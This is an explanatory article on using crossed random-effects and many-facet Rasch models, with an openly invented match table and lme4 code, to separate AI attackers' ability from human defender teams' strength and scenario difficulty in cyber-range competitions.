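# Separating AI attacker ability, human defender strength and scenario difficulty with crossed random-effects and Rasch-type models

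## Why is an AI attacker's success rate not enough?

When an AI system attacks a network that people are defending, the outcome depends on the attacker, the defending team and the network, and a success rate alone doesn't separate their effects. Crossed random-effects models and Rasch-type models are statistical methods for estimating how much each factor contributed to a set of results. Rasch-type models come from educational testing, where analysts use them to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers alone. Computer security poses a similar problem, with the defending team as a third factor.

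### What a live match is

A match is one live engagement between one AI attacker and one human defender team in one scenario, which consists of the network, the starting conditions and the attacker's objective. Matches usually take place on a cyber range, a network of machines that organisers build for exercises, where the attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. "Live" means that both sides act at once. The defenders change passwords, block connections and throw intruders out, and the attacker adapts. Anthropic has entered its Claude models in seven security competitions, and it uses this feature to distinguish the collegiate defence competitions from contests with a fixed set of puzzles.

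*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026) describes a security engineer on the red team at the American collegiate final of April 2026. He types instructions to AI agents on his laptop, and the agents try to plant malicious software on several dozen machines while he plans the next stage of his attack on a student team. The attacker is therefore a combination of a person and software. Its ability can still be measured if the combination stays the same from match to match, but it often doesn't. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), an account by a red-team member at the same final, describes an evening spent improving the agents' prompts between the first and second days, so strictly speaking the student team faced a different attacker on the second day.

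Many published tests of AI attackers have no opposing defender. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a hardened company network on which, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. A 100% success rate on that range therefore doesn't show how a model would fare against people, and an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

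### What counts as success

Scoring each match as a 1 or a 0 requires a definition of success, and the definition can change the result. In NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise of 2026, human attackers tried to black out virtual power grids. One of two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes and then recovered, while the other never lost it, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). The attackers beat one Irish team if success means causing a blackout at any point, but neither team if the power must still be out at the end.

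*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a compromise if the attacking agent gains control of the whole domain (the system that governs accounts across the network) or takes three or more machines by moving from one to the next. It counts a run as defended if the agent takes no machine, or takes one and gets no further. This rule is much clearer than most, but a run that ends with two machines taken and no control of the domain seems to fit neither category.

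A success rate can change greatly with the definition of success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) covers 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time if patching a weakness was enough, 23.9% if they also had to keep the service available, and 15.2% if they had to prevent every intrusion. The attackers gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time. Defence looked clearly easier than attack on the loosest definition, but the difference was not significant on the stricter ones.

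### The same attacker against different opposition

Even when the rule is fixed, an attacker's success rate changes with the opposition. Some of the cleanest evidence comes from experiments with AI defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent one attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, against a network of six machines holding six flags, digital tokens that show how far an intruder got. With no defender, it captured all six. With one defending agent on the main web server, it captured four, since it could enter through a second web server with the same flaw. With an agent on every machine, or a single agent with full access to all of them, it captured none. On a larger network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags with no defender and none against either of the two thorough defences. A lone defender on one machine made little difference there,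 and the attacker captured between 18 and 21 flags. The 21, one more than with no defender, is presumably due to variation between runs.

The network can matter just as much. Balassone and colleagues had the same model imitate five known hacking groups against two AI defenders on two networks, for a total of 20 runs. All ten runs on the enterprise network ended in compromise, and all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The attacker's overall success rate was therefore 50%, which doesn't describe its performance on either network. More runs on the enterprise network would have raised the rate without any change in the attacker.

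That human teams differ is hardly surprising, but the evidence needs some care. Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, studied the Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition of 2017, a two-day regional event. Eight teams of eight students each took over the network of the same fictional software company and defended it against a human red team. The study's abstract lists four scoring dimensions:

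- keeping the company's services running
- responding to incidents and reporting them
- completing business tasks that the organisers handed out during the event
- thwarting the red team

The methods section adds a fifth, the team leader's dealings with the company's chief executive. The red team worked from a list of goals, each worth a set number of points. One goal, a particular file on a mail server, was worth 250 points, which the red team gained and the blue team lost.

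All eight teams faced the same scenario and the same red team, but their scores varied on every dimension. Buchler and colleagues rescale each dimension to the same spread, so their plot shows the order of the teams but not the size of the gaps in points. Each team also played the event only once, so the data can't distinguish a good team from one that had a good weekend or one that scored well because the red team was busy elsewhere. Anthropic reports a case of such uneven attention in a 2025 qualifier, where the red team attacked Claude, which was defending, less aggressively than it attacked the human teams.

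In the same study, neither experience nor any of the researchers' other measures reliably predicted a team's red-team score. Average experience ranged from 1.45 years in the teams classed as novices to 3.4 years in those classed as experts, but its estimated effect on the score was −0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −1.47 to 1.27. Background was somewhat more useful for predicting how well a team kept services running, where teams whose members covered more roles scored higher. Eight teams are too few to show that experience is irrelevant, but the results suggest that a team's strength against attack has to be estimated from its matches, because nobody yet knows how to predict it from the team's background.

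### Eighteen invented matches

Public accounts of events where people faced AI agents tend to give little more than a finishing order. Examples are The Star's report and CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* (2026), a company's announcement about a Russian exercise in which defence teams investigated attacks by both AI agents and people. The data set below is invented and has three AI attackers (A, B and C), six human teams (D1 to D6) and three scenarios (S1 to S3). Every attacker meets every team once. Each cell gives the scenario, followed by 1 if the attacker succeeded or 0 if it failed.

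| Team (invented data) | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C | Attackers' successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | S1: 1 | S2: 1 | S3: 0 | 2/3 |
| D2 | S2: 1 | S3: 0 | S1: 1 | 2/3 |
| D3 | S3: 1 | S1: 1 | S2: 0 | 2/3 |
| D4 | S1: 1 | S3: 0 | S2: 0 | 1/3 |
| D5 | S2: 1 | S1: 1 | S3: 0 | 2/3 |
| D6 | S3: 0 | S2: 0 | S1: 0 | 0/3 |
| All teams | 5/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 9/18 |

By scenario, the attackers succeeded in 5 of 6 matches on S1, 3 of 6 on S2 and 1 of 6 on S3.

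Attacker A won 5/6 of its matches and B won 3/6, a gap of 0.33. Suppose instead that A had met only teams D1, D2 and D3, and B only D4, D5 and D6. A would have won 3 of 3 and B 1 of 3, a gap of 0.67. If the two halves had been swapped, each attacker would have won 2 of 3 and there would have been no gap. The gap changes only because the attackers face different teams, since their abilities stay the same and each meets scenarios S1, S2 and S3 exactly once in either half.

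Differences between scenarios can distort the comparison even more. If A had played only its two matches on S3 and B only its two on S1, A's success rate would have been 1/2 and B's 2/2, so B would have looked like the better attacker.

Each team's row covers only three matches, so it is weak evidence of the team's strength. D6 kept out all three attackers, but even if fair coin tosses decided all 18 matches, the chance that at least one of the six teams would do so would be 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55%.

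### Odds and logits

Separating the contributions of attacker, defender and scenario requires a scale on which they can be added and subtracted, and probabilities are awkward for this. If an easier scenario raises an attacker's success rate by 0.33, then attacker A, which already succeeds at a rate of 0.83, would end up above 1.

The usual remedy is to work with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the invented data, A has a success rate of 5/6, so its odds are (5/6)/(1/6) = 5 and its logit is ln 5 = 1.61. B has a success rate of 3/6, so its odds are 1 and its logit is 0. The difference of 1.61 between their logits means that A's odds are five times B's.

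A logit x converts back to odds of eˣ and a probability of eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Suppose A faces a team one logit stronger than the average of those it has met. Its logit falls from 1.61 to 0.61, its odds fall to about 1.84, and its probability of success falls to 1.84/2.84, or 0.65. The same one-logit drop takes B from 0 to −1 and lowers its probability of success from 0.50 to 0.27. One logit of defence therefore changes the probability by different amounts at different points on the scale, but the probability always stays between 0 and 1. Rasch-type models subtract the team's strength and the scenario's difficulty from the attacker's ability, all on this scale.

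A success rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, and short series of matches often produce such rates, as happened with D6.

### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

Analysts call each of these contributions an effect and can treat it as fixed or random. They estimate a fixed effect for its own sake, without assuming any distribution across the group. They treat a random effect as a draw from a distribution, and either estimate the distribution's spread from the data or give the spread a prior, which is a range of plausible values set beforehand. Treating the teams as random effects expresses a judgement that D1 to D6 represent a wider population of teams, and that before seeing the results there is no particular reason to expect one to be stronger than another. The teams need not have been selected at random.

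Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on the question. Someone choosing between A and B cares about those two systems, so it is natural to treat the attackers as fixed. The same person probably has no interest in D4 itself and wants to know how A would do against a team it has never met. That requires an estimate of how much teams vary, which a random effect provides. The documentation for vitals, a tidyverse package for evaluating language models, applies the same distinction to an ordinary question-and-answer test. Three language models answer the same questions three times each, with models as fixed effects and questions as random effects. The odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT 4.1, with a 90% interval from 0.92 to 3.26, so the data were compatible with no difference.

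Two factors, such as attackers and defenders, are crossed when their members meet in different combinations. Attackers are nested in defenders when each attacker faces only one defender. The American collegiate competitions include both arrangements. At the western regional, as Qweary describes it, every red-team member could attack every blue team, so attackers and teams were crossed. At the national final, each blue team had its own two to four attackers, who almost never touched another team's network, so the attackers were nested in the teams. If such a group does well, its members may be skilled or the blue team may be weak, and their results against that one team are not enough to tell which.

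When attackers work side by side in a crossed design, a success can't always be credited to one of them. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, Qweary (2026) mentions passing captured access to colleagues and finishing attacks that others had begun. Running each match with one attacker, one defending team and a clean copy of the network avoids this problem.

The invented matches cross attackers with teams completely. A and B face the same six teams, so a strong or weak team affects both of their records. In the curtailed version, A faces only D1, D2 and D3, and B faces only D4, D5 and D6. The teams are then nested in the attackers, and the gap of 0.67 includes any difference between the two groups of teams. Even in the full table, A and B did not meet each team in the same scenario (against D1, A played S1 and B played S2), so comparing them team by team still requires an estimate of how much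 harder one scenario is than another.

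## How does a Rasch model describe attackers, defenders and scenarios at once?

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published a model in 1960 for tests in which a person either solves an item or fails it. Each person has an ability and each item a difficulty, and subtracting the difficulty from the ability gives the logit of success:

logit P(person solves item) = ability − difficulty

Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a logit of 0, which means an even chance of success. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item. Maximum likelihood estimates abilities by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. According to *A User's Guide to FACETS* (Linacre, 2023), the manual for a program that fits Rasch models, a person's estimate is the ability at which the predicted number of successes equals the number achieved.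 Two people who took the same items and solved the same number of them therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved.

An analyst could apply this model to matches by treating the attacker as the person and the defending team as the item, but the model would have no term for the network. In the invented data, attackers succeeded in 5 of 6 matches on S1 and 1 of 6 on S3, a difference too large to leave out of the model.

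### The third factor

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) subtracts further factors, or facets, in the same way. Language examiners use it because the mark on an essay depends on the candidate, the task and the rater. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), fitted it to the marks that 18 raters gave in a writing test. The most severe and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart, nearly a third of the 14.93 logits between the strongest and weakest candidates, even though the raters had trained extensively to agree with each other. A severe rater lowers a candidate's marks much as a strong defending team lowers an attacker's chance of success.

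Linacre's equation covers marks on a scale with several steps, and each step has its own barrier:

log odds of mark k rather than k − 1 = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − barrier k

A match scored 1 or 0 has only one step, so there is only one barrier, and it becomes a constant. With its sign reversed and the name μ, the equation for a match is

logit P(attacker succeeds) = μ + θ − δ − β

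where θ is the attacker's ability, δ the team's strength and β the scenario's difficulty.

We can make a prediction by assuming that the effects in the invented data have the values below. These are round numbers that roughly resemble the results, not estimates from a fit.

| Factor (invented values) | Effects in logits |
|---|---|
| Attacker ability θ | A 1.2, B 0, C −1.2 |
| Team strength δ | D1, D2, D3 and D5 −0.3 each, D4 0.3, D6 0.9 |
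| Scenario difficulty β | S1 −1, S2 0, S3 1 |
| Constant μ | 0 |

For attacker A against team D6 on scenario S3, the logit is 0 + 1.2 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.7. The odds of success are e^−0.7, or about 0.50, so the probability of success is 0.50/1.50, or about 0.33. Attacker A lost that match. On S1, the same attacker and team would have a logit of 1.3 and a probability of 0.79.

Linacre's rule shows how a fit would change these values. A's win probabilities for its six matches add up to 4.4, but A won 5. With the other effects fixed, maximum likelihood would therefore raise A's ability until the sum reached 5. No finite strength satisfies the rule for D6, which kept out every attacker, because the predicted number of successes against it stays above 0 however strong the team is.

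### What it means to add the effects

Subtracting the equation for attacker B from the equation for attacker A, with the same team and scenario, cancels μ, δ and β and leaves θ_A − θ_B. The gap between two attackers in logits is therefore the same against every team and in every scenario, but the gap in probability varies, as three match-ups under the invented values show.

| Match-up (invented values) | A's logit and probability | B's logit and probability | Gap in probability |
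|---|---|---|---|
| D1 on S1 | 2.5, 0.924 | 1.3, 0.786 | 0.138 |
| D6 on S2 | 0.3, 0.574 | −0.9, 0.289 | 0.285 |
| D6 on S3 | −0.7, 0.332 | −1.9, 0.130 | 0.202 |

A's odds are 3.3 times B's in every row, so A's advantage is constant under this model. The gap between their percentages is twice as large against D6 on S2 as against D1 on S1 because probabilities have less room to differ when both attackers are likely to win.

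Specialists in testing value this property and call it measurement invariance or specific objectivity. If the data fit the model, the comparison of two candidates doesn't depend on which items or raters they got, and the Council of Europe chapter presents this as the main advantage of Rasch models over their rivals. However, the equation has no term for an attacker that is unusually good against one team, perhaps because it exploits web servers well and that team neglects them. Fitting the equation doesn't make the gap constant, so whether it is constant has to be checked against the results.

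Linacre describes two attitudes to results that don't fit the model. Statisticians tend to trust the data and look for a model that explains them. Rasch analysts start from the quantity they want to measure and regard results that don't fit as distorted measurements, perhaps because the scoring key was wrong or the students were bored. That makes sense for an examination board, which can drop a faulty question, but less so for security testing, where a mediocre attacker getting past the strongest team may be the most important result of the event.

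### Where the zero lies

Suppose we add 2 to the ability of all three attackers and 2 to the strength of all six teams. A's ability becomes 3.2 and D6's strength 2.9, but the logit of their match on S3 is still 3.2 − 2.9 − 1 = −0.7. All the other predictions stay the same too, so we couldn't tell which set of values is right from any number of matches. The same happens if we add 2 to every scenario's difficulty and 2 to μ. We can estimate the differences within each group from the results, but the analyst has to set the zero point by convention.

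A common choice is to make the effects in each group sum to zero, as the invented values do. The constant μ is then the logit for an average attacker against an average team in an average scenario. This removes one free value from each group. The model for the invented data has 13 numbers (μ and 12 effects), of which ten are free: μ, two attacker effects, five team effects and two scenario effects. Eighteen results, each 1 or 0, are little data for estimating ten numbers.

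Eckes instead centred the raters and the marking criteria on zero and left the candidates uncentred. Doing the same with matches means centring the teams and scenarios and dropping μ. An attacker's value is then its logit against an average team in an average scenario, which is usually what people want to know.

A Bayesian analyst can get a similar result from a prior with a mean of zero. In the code from *Fitting Bayesian item response models in Stata and Stan* (2016), each person's ability is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplied by a spread that the program estimates. The model fits the data equally well wherever the zero lies, so the prior determines its position by favouring values close to zero.

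Making the effects sum to zero centres the scale on the average of the six teams that played, while a zero-mean prior centres it on the average of the population they came from. If the standard deviation among teams is 1 logit, the average of six randomly drawn teams typically differs from the population average by 1/√6, or about 0.4 logits. Only a claim about how A would do against teams in general, rather than against these six, has to include that uncertainty.

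The zero point of a Rasch scale is set by convention, so an ability of 1.2 from one event can't be compared with an ability of 0.5 from another unless the two events share enough attackers, teams or scenarios to put both estimates on one scale.

### The same model as a mixed regression

The members of the Rasch family are also ordinary regression models, and general statistical software can fit many of them. *Explanatory Item Response Models*, a book that Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson edited in 2004, develops this view. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, divide the Rasch model into three steps, which work for a match as follows:

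1. Add up the effects. For A against D6 on S3, the sum is −0.7.
2. Convert the sum from a logit to a probability, in this case 0.33.
3. Draw a result of 1 with that probability, and 0 otherwise.

The sum in step 1 is a regression on indicator variables. The invented data have 12 indicators, one for each attacker, each team and each scenario. For every match, three of them are 1 and the other nine are 0. Steps 2 and 3 make the model a logistic regression. If at least one group of effects is random, it becomes a logistic mixed model, which is a type of generalized linear mixed model. The effects are crossed because the same team meets several attackers in several scenarios.

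*Estimating the Multilevel Rasch Model* (Doran, Bates and colleagues, 2007) showed how to fit such models with crossed or partially crossed random effects. The aim was to account for the way pupils from one classroom, or questions about one reading passage, tend to produce related results. Matches can have the same problem if several teams come from one college or several scenarios reuse one network. Partial crossing is common in matches because few organisers can have every attacker meet every team in every scenario.

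*IRT models and mixed models*, a course by De Boeck and Cho (2011), describes the second and third steps in another way, which helps show how large a logit is. In this version, every match has a hidden score, which is the sum of the effects plus a random amount, and the attacker succeeds if the score is at least 0. The random amount covers everything peculiar to the match, such as whether a defender happened to check the right log at the right moment. It follows a logistic distribution with a variance of 3.29, or a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits. A one-logit advantage is therefore only a little more than half a standard deviation of the random amount, so a single match is weak evidence of who is better.

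The program lme4, a package for the statistical language R, can fit the model from one line:

```
glmer(success ~ -1 + attacker + (1 | team) + (1 | scenario),
      family = binomial, data = matches)
```

The data need one row per match, with columns for the attacker, the team, the scenario and the result. The terms do the following:

- `success` is the result, 1 or 0, and `family = binomial` makes the regression logistic.
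- `-1` removes the common constant, so that each attacker gets a value of its own instead of a difference from the first attacker on the list.
- `attacker` gives each attacker a fixed effect. Because there is no separate constant, the value for A is μ + θ_A.
- `(1 | team)` gives each team a random effect. The 1 stands for a constant that the team adds to the logit of all its matches, and the bar means that this constant varies from team to team.
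- `(1 | scenario)` does the same for the scenarios.

According to *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014), separate terms for the groups suit crossed factors, whereas `(1 | team/scenario)` would nest the scenarios within the teams. The package assumes that random effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero. This sets the zero point for teams and scenarios, so the attackers' values are logits against an average team and scenario.

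Beginners may misread the signs in the output, because the package adds all effects while the equation subtracts δ and β. A team with a reported effect of −0.9 is therefore a strong one, with δ = 0.9. De Boeck and colleagues give the same warning about items, whose effects are reported as easiness. Beginners may also call the wrong function, because the papers of 2007 and 2011 use `lmer`, which used to accept success-or-failure data. *Multi-level Rasch Model Per Douglas Bates' paper* (Simon, 2020) quotes a message from Ben Bolker, one of the package's developers, explaining that they have switched this off and that users now need `glmer`.

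### Which factors to make random

The formula treats teams and scenarios as random effects and attackers as fixed effects, because the organisers usually want to know about the named AI systems. Suppose the standard deviation among teams is 1 logit. Under the invented values, A's probability of success on S2 is 0.77 against an average team, 0.55 against a team one standard deviation stronger and 0.90 against a team one standard deviation weaker. The range from 0.55 to 0.90 is a forecast for A against a team it has not faced before.

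De Boeck and Cho describe the fixed-effect fallacy, experimental psychologists' term for treating the stimuli in an experiment as fixed. A result that holds for 20 particular words may not hold for words in general, and the usual fixed-effects calculation does not account for the difference. An organiser who treats six student teams as fixed and then writes about human defenders in general makes the same mistake.

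There is also a technical reason to treat teams as a random effect. De Boeck and colleagues point out that treating both persons and items as fixed leads to inconsistent estimates, meaning that the error doesn't vanish as the data grow. If each new team plays only three matches, every new team adds another unknown strength to estimate, and the imprecision in those strengths keeps distorting the estimates for attackers and scenarios. A random effect avoids this by estimating one spread of strengths for all the teams.

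Not everyone accepts random effects for items. *Rasch with lme4* (2009), a discussion on a statistical mailing list, includes the objection that test designers choose most items because they test something obvious, so it is optimistic to assume the items follow a neat distribution. Harold Doran, in a reply Jorgensen quotes in the same discussion, answered that testing someone's knowledge of R with a few questions gives a very narrow view, and that the results would vary a lot with another set of equally suitable questions.

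Both arguments apply to scenarios. When organisers build one easy, one medium and one hard network, they choose the spread of difficulty themselves, so the estimated variance partly reflects that choice. But hardly anyone cares about S1, S2 and S3 themselves, so Doran's argument seems more important, provided that the published results describe how the organisers chose the networks. The case is easier for teams, although teams that qualify for a national final represent good student teams, not companies' security staff.

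It can make sense to treat attackers as random too if there are many of them. A laboratory might test 20 versions of an agent that differ in their prompts and tools, with three matches each. The version with the best record will probably have been lucky as well as good, and a random effect corrects for some of that luck by moving its estimate towards the average. The estimated spread among versions would also help to predict how the next version of the same kind might do. With random attackers, the formula becomes `success ~ 1 + (1 | attacker) + (1 | team) + (1 | scenario)`, which includes the constant μ again.

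The arguments against treating attackers as random effects are stronger when there are only a few named systems. Three attackers are too few to estimate the spread of a population well, and it is unclear what that population would be. AI systems also tend to improve from one release to the next, so a new system isn't a draw from the same distribution as its predecessors. If it is much better than they are, modelling them all as draws from one distribution would pull its estimate down towards theirs. That error is especially serious for a developer trying to find out whether a system is dangerous.

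Fixed effects are therefore the natural choice for attackers A, B and C, but random effects are probably better for a dozen or more variants of one agent. For numbers in between, both versions are worth fitting. Jorgensen gives similar advice to anyone who doubts the normality assumption, since conclusions that hold across a range of models are more trustworthy.

### Attack and defence in football

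Sports statisticians have long had to separate attack from defence. In 1982, M. J. Maher modelled the goals a football team scores as a random count whose average is the team's attacking strength multiplied by the opponent's defensive weakness. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, much like θ − δ. In a 2010 Bayesian version, Gianluca Baio and Marta Blangiardo wrote the logarithm of the scoring rate as the sum of an attack effect, a defence effect and, for the home side, a home advantage. They treated the attack and defence effects as draws from common distributions.

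Home advantage is similar to scenario difficulty in that it affects the match but isn't a property of either opponent. The football model also needs a fixed zero point, because adding the same amount to every club's attack term and subtracting it from every club's defence term leaves every prediction unchanged.

Football provides much more data, however. In a league of 20 clubs, each club plays 38 matches a season, and each match gives two goal counts. A team in the invented data plays only three matches, each recorded as a success or a failure. Football clubs also both attack and defend, whereas here the AI systems only attack and the human teams only defend. With a single scenario, the match model reduces to a paired-comparison model with two kinds of player. Linacre's manual includes a paired-comparison analysis of league baseball, where clubs are the only kind of player and any club can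 meet any other. Here, attackers A and B never meet, so comparing them always depends on the teams they have faced.

Baio and Blangiardo also found that their common distributions pulled the best and worst clubs too far towards the average, so they allowed separate groups of clubs with different averages. If attackers are treated as random effects, the estimate for an AI system far ahead of the others could be pulled towards the average in the same way.

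### Explaining the differences with covariates

The model so far estimates that D6 is strong without giving any reason. Explanatory item response models add covariates, which are measured properties of the persons, the items or the combination of the two. For matches, they might include the team's years of experience, the attacker's token budget (the amount of text that the model may read and write during a match) and whether the network has monitoring tools. A team's strength then has an explained and an unexplained part:

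δ = γ × experience + u

γ is the number of logits that each year of experience adds, with experience measured from its average, and u is a random effect for whatever else makes the team strong or weak. Suppose the variance among teams is 1.00 without experience in the model and 0.64 with it. Experience accounts for 36% of the variance, and the unexplained standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.8 logits. Knowing a new team's experience makes forecasts for it more precise. Estimates for teams with few matches also improve, because the model pulls each estimate towards the expected strength of a team with that much experience rather than the average of all teams.

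It is important to keep the error term, u, in the equation. De Boeck and colleagues report that models in which item properties fully explain difficulty are almost always rejected by the data, and that an error term solves this by allowing imperfect prediction. In their example, 316 people answered 24 items about whether they would curse, scold or shout in situations such as a bus failing to stop for them. Instead of estimating 24 separate item effects, they predicted difficulty from the type of behaviour, whether another person was to blame, and whether the item asked what people would want to do or would actually do. These properties evidently explained most of the variation between items, since cursing and shouting differed by 1.9 logits, while the unexplained standard deviation among items was 0.21 logits for wanting and 0.46 for doing. Item properties could not explain the differences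 between people, which had a standard deviation of 1.37 logits.

Covariates are also useful when the teams clearly come from different populations. If half are students and half are professionals, a single normal distribution may describe them badly. A covariate for team type gives each group its own average.

If attacker A always has a budget of 10 million tokens and attacker B always has 2 million, the model can't separate the effect of the token budget from the attackers' fixed effects, since any advantage of A could be due to either. To separate them, the organisers would have to run the same attacker with different budgets. Monitoring tools that are present in some scenarios and absent in others raise a similar problem. With scenarios as random effects, the model can estimate the tools' effect, but it does so by comparing different networks, and the monitored networks may be harder for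 other reasons. Switching the tools on and off in the same network gives much better evidence.

Adding a covariate that varies from match to match can seem to increase the differences between teams. The model fixes the variance of the luck in each match at 3.29 on the logit scale, so it can't fall when a covariate explains part of that luck. Suppose that changes in the token budget contribute a variance of 1 and the analyst leaves them out. They then count as luck, and the total variance of 4.29 is rescaled to 3.29, which multiplies all the other effects by about √(3.29/4.29), or 0.88. A true standard deviation of 1.0 among teams appears as 0.88 and rises back to 1.0 when the analyst adds the budget to the model. A fall in the unexplained variance is therefore easy to interpret when the added covariate is a property of the teams, such as experience, but not when it changes between matches.

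Even for studying how experience relates to team strength, more matches can't replace more teams. If the eight student teams that Buchler and colleagues studied had played many more matches, the researchers could have measured the teams' strengths better, but they would still have had only eight values of experience to compare with those strengths.

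## Which match schedules allow the three effects to be told apart?

Comparing AI attackers fairly requires a connected schedule, one whose matches overlap enough to place every attacker, team and scenario on one scale. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Facets program, explains the idea with a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Here, each attacker, team and scenario is a point, and each match joins the three that took part. If no path links two attackers, the results can't show which is better, however many matches there are. With three factors, the results may not show this even when a path exists.

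### Schedules that split in two

*Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) gives an example with four people and four test items. Two people take items 1 and 2, the other two take items 3 and 4, and everybody solves exactly one item. The four people look equally able only if we assume the two pairs of items are equally hard. If items 3 and 4 were 2 logits harder and the people who took them were 2 logits more able, the model would predict the same results, because ability minus difficulty would be unchanged for the items each person took. The second pair of people would then be 2 logits more able than the first.

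The same thing happens with matches if D1, D2 and D3 meet only attacker A on S1, and the other teams meet only B and C on S2 and S3.

| Team (invented schedule) | Matches |
|---|---|
| D1, D2, D3 | A on S1 |
| D4 | B on S2, C on S3 |
| D5 | B on S3, C on S2 |
| D6 | B on S2, C on S3 |

Under the effects assumed earlier, A's logit against D1 on S1 is 1.2 + 0.3 + 1 = 2.5. If A's ability were −0.8 and S1's difficulty −3, the logit would be −0.8 + 0.3 + 3, which is also 2.5. A is better than B in the first version and worse in the second, and repeating these nine matches would never show which version is right. Only some comparisons can still be made despite the split.

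| Comparison | Can the split schedule provide it? |
|---|---|
| D1, D2 and D3 with each other | Yes |
| D4, D5 and D6 with each other | Yes |
| B with C | Yes |
| S2 with S3 | Yes |
| A with B or C | No |
| S1 with S2 or S3 | No |
| D1, D2 or D3 with D4, D5 or D6 | No |

B and C remain comparable because D4 and D5 each faced both attackers, with the scenarios swapped, so the difference between S2 and S3 cancels out. The three lost comparisons affect the results only through their sum, so if attackers do better in the first group, A may be a better attacker, the teams there may be weaker or S1 may be easier.

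Two extra matches would connect the schedule. B against D1 on S1 would compare B with A under identical conditions, and A against D4 on S1 would compare D4 with D1 in the same way. The difference between the scenarios would then follow by subtraction. But each of those comparisons would rest on a single success or failure.

With three factors, a schedule can connect every attacker, team and scenario without separating their effects. In an example from Winsteps, two judges mark eight people, four of whom perform one task and four another. The judges link all eight, but if the first four get lower marks, they may be less able or their task may be harder. The same problem would arise if D1, D2 and D3 met all three attackers on S1 while D4, D5 and D6 met them all on S2. The attackers would link all the teams and both scenarios, but nobody could distinguish a strong group of teams from a hard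 scenario. To separate the two, some teams would have to play both scenarios.

Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* therefore uses a stricter rule, under which two groups of results join only if they share members of two factors, such as the same team and the same scenario. A very sparse plan can pass this test. In the demonstration, 32 people write three essays each and only one of 12 judges marks each essay, but all 96 marks join into one set. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* notes that having every judge mark every essay would take 1,152 marks, but that the smaller plan gives low precision. With a twelfth of the data, standard errors would be about 3.5 (√12) times as large if every mark were equally informative.

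### The balance of the invented schedule

In the original 18 matches, each of the six teams faces each of the three attackers once and plays each of the three scenarios once. Each team has a different one of the six possible ways to match scenarios to attackers, so each attacker plays each scenario twice.

This balance makes it easy to see that the schedule is connected. The average of A's six logits is μ + θ_A, minus the average strength of the six teams and minus the average difficulty of the three scenarios. The same two terms are subtracted in B's average, so the difference between the averages is θ_A − θ_B. The same argument works for any two teams or any two scenarios. The subtracted terms cancel exactly for logits but only roughly for success rates.

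Oddly, the schedule fails the joining rule. The rule joins A's two matches on S1, against D1 and D4, and forms eight other pairs in the same way. It stops there because no two of the nine pairs share members of two factors. Winsteps warns that Facets may wrongly report some unusual forms of connected data as disconnected, so a report of disconnection from such a rule needs a second check. The rank of the table of indicator variables, which is the number of independent quantities that the schedule can determine, gives a definite answer. The model has ten free parameters, and the rank is ten for the full schedule but eight for the split one, so the split schedule needs at least two more matches.

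Cancelling one of the 18 matches would unbalance the schedule but leave it connected. Larger departures from the plan could disconnect it. Linacre warns that pairs of raters who are supposed to change partners sometimes don't, so organisers should check the matches that took place as well as the ones they planned.

### Why random effects hide the problem

If the schedule is disconnected, an ordinary logistic regression in R with fixed effects for all three factors reports some coefficients as NA. The mixed model with random teams and scenarios still gives an estimate for every attacker, and those estimates may show no sign of the problem.

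The missing information comes from the assumed distributions. The model treats all teams as draws from one population, so it assumes that the two groups of teams have the same expected average. It makes the same assumption about S1 and the other two scenarios. Any remaining difference between the groups' results must then be due to the attackers.

Under the invented values, A is 1.8 logits better than the average of B and C. But the teams A faces are 0.6 logits weaker on average than the others, and its only scenario is 1.5 logits easier than the average of S2 and S3. If the teams repeated the nine matches of the split schedule thousands of times without learning, the mixed model's estimate of A's advantage would approach 1.8 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 3.9 logits.

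Its interval would at least be wide. Suppose the standard deviations among teams and among scenarios are both known to be 1 logit. The difference between the averages of two groups of three teams then has a standard deviation of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82. The difference between one scenario and the average of two others has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/2), or 1.22. The combined standard deviation is 1.47 logits. The 95% interval for A's advantage would therefore run from about 1.0 to 6.8, and further repeats wouldn't narrow it.

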